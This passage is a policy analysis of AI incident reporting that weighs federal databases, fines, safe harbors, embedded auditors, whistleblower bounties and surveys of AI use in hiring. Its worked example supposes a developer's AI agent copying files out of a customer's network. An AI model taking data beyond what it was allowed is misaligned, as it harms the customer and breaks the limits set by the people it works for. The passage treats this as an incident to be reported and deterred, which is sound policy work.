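- The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants Congress to set up a voluntary national hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards. It cites existing systems for aviation and cybersecurity.
- The Future Society, a non-profit organization, wants a federal database so that companies can look for common causes across incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*.
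- *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by an AI insurance company, proposes an anonymized database at NIST and another that insurers would share. It also wants mandatory disclosure of severe incidents.

The insurance proposal has the most specific evidence. American insurers pooled their closed malpractice claims, and the lessons helped sharply reduce patient deaths. But those claims came from many operations and doctors, and anonymity would be harder to preserve among so few frontier developers. Insurers also have a commercial interest in seeing one another's data.

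Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries and found that few systems both produce safety lessons and hold companies accountable. Companies tell more to an agency that can't punish them, such as NASA, but such an agency can't force them to report. This favours two channels for AI, with severe incidents reported to a regulator and near misses to an agency that can't issue fines. That agency would have to keep its files from the regulator, which will be hard to defend politically if a file turns out to contain an early warning of a disaster.

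### Fines and leniency

Raising the fine is the simplest change a legislature can make, but a large fine also encourages trivial reports and gives companies more reason to avoid learning what they would have to report. Insurers could also press companies to disclose incidents by requiring a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests. A developer with a $20 million claim would then lose far more by withholding the report than SB 53 could fine it. But the report might go only to the insurer, and a company could still hide an incident by not making a claim.

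Proposals for leniency use the term "safe harbor" for two protections. The first covers outsiders who test AI systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose it for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practices, so that a developer can't sue them or close their accounts for finding a problem. In 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for similar protection. In the inequality, this protection raises p, the chance that someone discovers an omission.

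The second kind of safe harbor protects the developer itself, which lowers D, the cost of disclosure. Brundage and colleagues are much more cautious about this kind, warning that a broad liability shield in exchange for a shallow audit would give companies "something for nothing". Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid mandatory reporting if they tested a model sufficiently before release and published a summary. That seems a poor trade, since incident reports are useful for revealing problems that testing missed.

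*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* makes a more limited proposal, to give companies that disclose near misses liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits. This would forgive little actual harm, but the precedents are weaker than they look. Of the 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compare, four clearly shield reporters from liability. Those shields mostly protect doctors and pilots, and only the one for vaccines also covers manufacturers. An AI developer reporting its own near miss is a company, so its position is closer to Southwest Airlines' than to a pilot's.

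### How to find omissions

Brundage and colleagues propose that some auditors work inside AI companies with at least as much access as ordinary employees, as examiners already do at the largest American banks. They admit that auditors can't yet rule out deliberate deception, since a company could disable a safeguard or run an unrecorded model without leaving much evidence. An auditor who depends on the company's fees may also hesitate to report an omission.

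Another proposal is to pay bounties to whistleblowers. If 30 employees know about an incident and a bounty raises each one's chance of telling the regulator from 1% to 3%, the chance that at least one does rises from 26% to 60%. But a bounty that grows with the fine could tempt an employee to wait while the violation gets worse.

The regulator could also compare developers' reports with users' complaints and insurance claims, much as Michigan uses hospital records to find unreported amputations. But companies would tell their insurers less if they knew the regulator would see their claims.

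### A worked example

Suppose a developer's agent copies files out of a customer's network. As in the first section, disclosure would cost the developer $10 million. Here that consists of $5 million in business lost to bad publicity, a $3 million fine for poor safeguards, and $2 million in repairs and compensation. If the developer stays silent and someone finds out, it pays $12 million plus F, the fine for nondisclosure. It reports if

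D < p(D′ + F).

The table starts with a $1 million fine and a 20% chance of detection. Each later row differs only in the changes listed. Confidential filing eliminates the $5 million loss caused by publicity, and the discount halves the safety fine for developers that report themselves.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Fine above which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rule | $10 million | $2.6 million | $38 million |
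| $10 million fine | $10 million | $4.4 million | $38 million |
| Outside access raises detection to 50% | $10 million | $6.5 million | $8 million |
| Confidential filing | $5 million | $2.6 million | $13 million |
| Discount | $8.5 million | $2.6 million | $30.5 million |
| Confidential filing and discount | $3.5 million | $2.6 million | $5.5 million |
| Confidential filing and 50% detection | $5 million | $6.5 million | No fine needed |

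No single change makes disclosure cheaper for the developer than silence, but confidential filing and better detection together do, unless the developer sees more than a 30% chance that its report will leak. The two changes also nearly double what the incident costs the developer, from $2.6 million to $5 million, which gives it more reason to prevent incidents. Adding the discount would reduce that cost to $3.5 million without producing any more reports.

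An organization could still undermine this rule by filing a vague report. If that report costs $1 million to write and halves the chance of discovery to 25%, its expected cost is $4.25 million, less than the $5 million for an honest report. Raising the fine above $4 million removes that advantage, so a fairly modest fine is enough once the other conditions are in place.

A $5 million fine, however, would encourage defensive over-reporting. A company would find a $5,000 filing worthwhile if there were a 0.2% chance that the rule covered the event, compared with 2.5% under the starting rule. The regulator could limit over-reporting by using factual criteria for what must be reported and by not fining a company that recorded a reasonable decision not to report.

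The developer might also avoid looking for incidents. If outside auditors see only what the developer has recorded, an incident it never noticed still has a 20% chance of coming to light, at an expected cost of $2.4 million. Looking and reporting costs $5 million, plus perhaps $500,000 for monitoring, so not looking saves $3.1 million. A duty based on what the developer has the capacity to know could remove that saving. Missing monitoring is easier to spot than a missing report. If an inspector would notice it 80% of the time, a fine of about $3.9 million for not monitoring would make not looking more expensive than looking and reporting.

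All these figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If compensation cost $20 million instead of a small part of $2 million, confidentiality and a discount would do much less to encourage reporting, because neither reduces what the developer owes its victims.

### Asking about AI use

Rules about AI use need a different design. The main difficulty is asking in a way that gets a meaningful answer.

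Suppose a form asks 1,000 employers whether they use software to rank job applicants, and 400 of them do. A narrow definition lets 250 of those decide that their software doesn't count. Of the other 150, 100 leave the box empty because they expect bad publicity. Only 50 tick it, so the regulator concludes that 5% of employers use such software, when the true share is 40%. The regulator has no way to correct the figure, as is also the case under New York City's hiring law.

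A broader definition with a heavy fine could instead lead employers to over-report AI use. Some might tick the box because their email program has a spam filter. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show whether a firm uses AI to rank 200 applicants or two million.

A rule could instead require every employer to report neutral counts, such as how many applications it received, how many of them software scored or ranked, and how many it rejected before a person read them. Nobody would have to decide whether the software "substantially" assisted a decision or caused a layoff. Because every employer must answer, reporting a number wouldn't single anyone out, and an employer could hide its use of the software only by giving a false number. The counts may still be unreliable, since a recruiter who glances at a rejection for two seconds could count as having read the application. The form would also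 burden thousands of employers that use no such software.

Counts of use would also let regulators turn incident totals into rates, which they can't do with NHTSA's crash reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends estimating exposure separately from harm for this reason.

Sampling employers costs less than requiring all of them to report, and it allows closer checks. If 40% of employers use ranking software, an accurate study of 300 chosen at random would usually come within about 5.5 percentage points of that figure. Inspectors could interview recruiters and examine the software instead of relying on a form. But the study wouldn't show whether any particular employer outside the sample uses the software. And if there were 10,000 employers, each would have only a 3% chance of being selected, which is too low to deter much concealment.

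A survey of individual workers can also keep each person's answer private. In one version of randomized response, each person secretly flips a coin, says "yes" on heads and tells the truth on tails, so a "yes" reveals little about any one person. If 70% say "yes", about 50 points come from people who flipped heads. The other 20 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 40%. With a sample of 300, this method roughly doubles the margin of error. It would not work well for a company's legal filing, because the state can't hold anyone responsible for a random answer.

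Independent measurement of AI use doesn't require asking the user. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that host AI models could publish regular reports on how much different parts of the economy use them. Developers have a lot of room to improve, since they averaged only 15% for disclosing their models' effects on society in a 2024 transparency index. An individual employer would struggle to falsify a host's data, but the host may not know whether a request helped to reject an applicant or to write the job advertisement. The data would also miss models that companies run on their own computers.

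A random sample checked against hosts' data seems better than a checkbox on a form for estimating how common AI use is, and neither requires a fine for underreporting. But an applicant who wants to know whether software rejected her needs a notice from the employer. A regulator could test whether employers meet a duty to notify by submitting fictitious applications, then asking those that sent no notice to show how they made their decisions.
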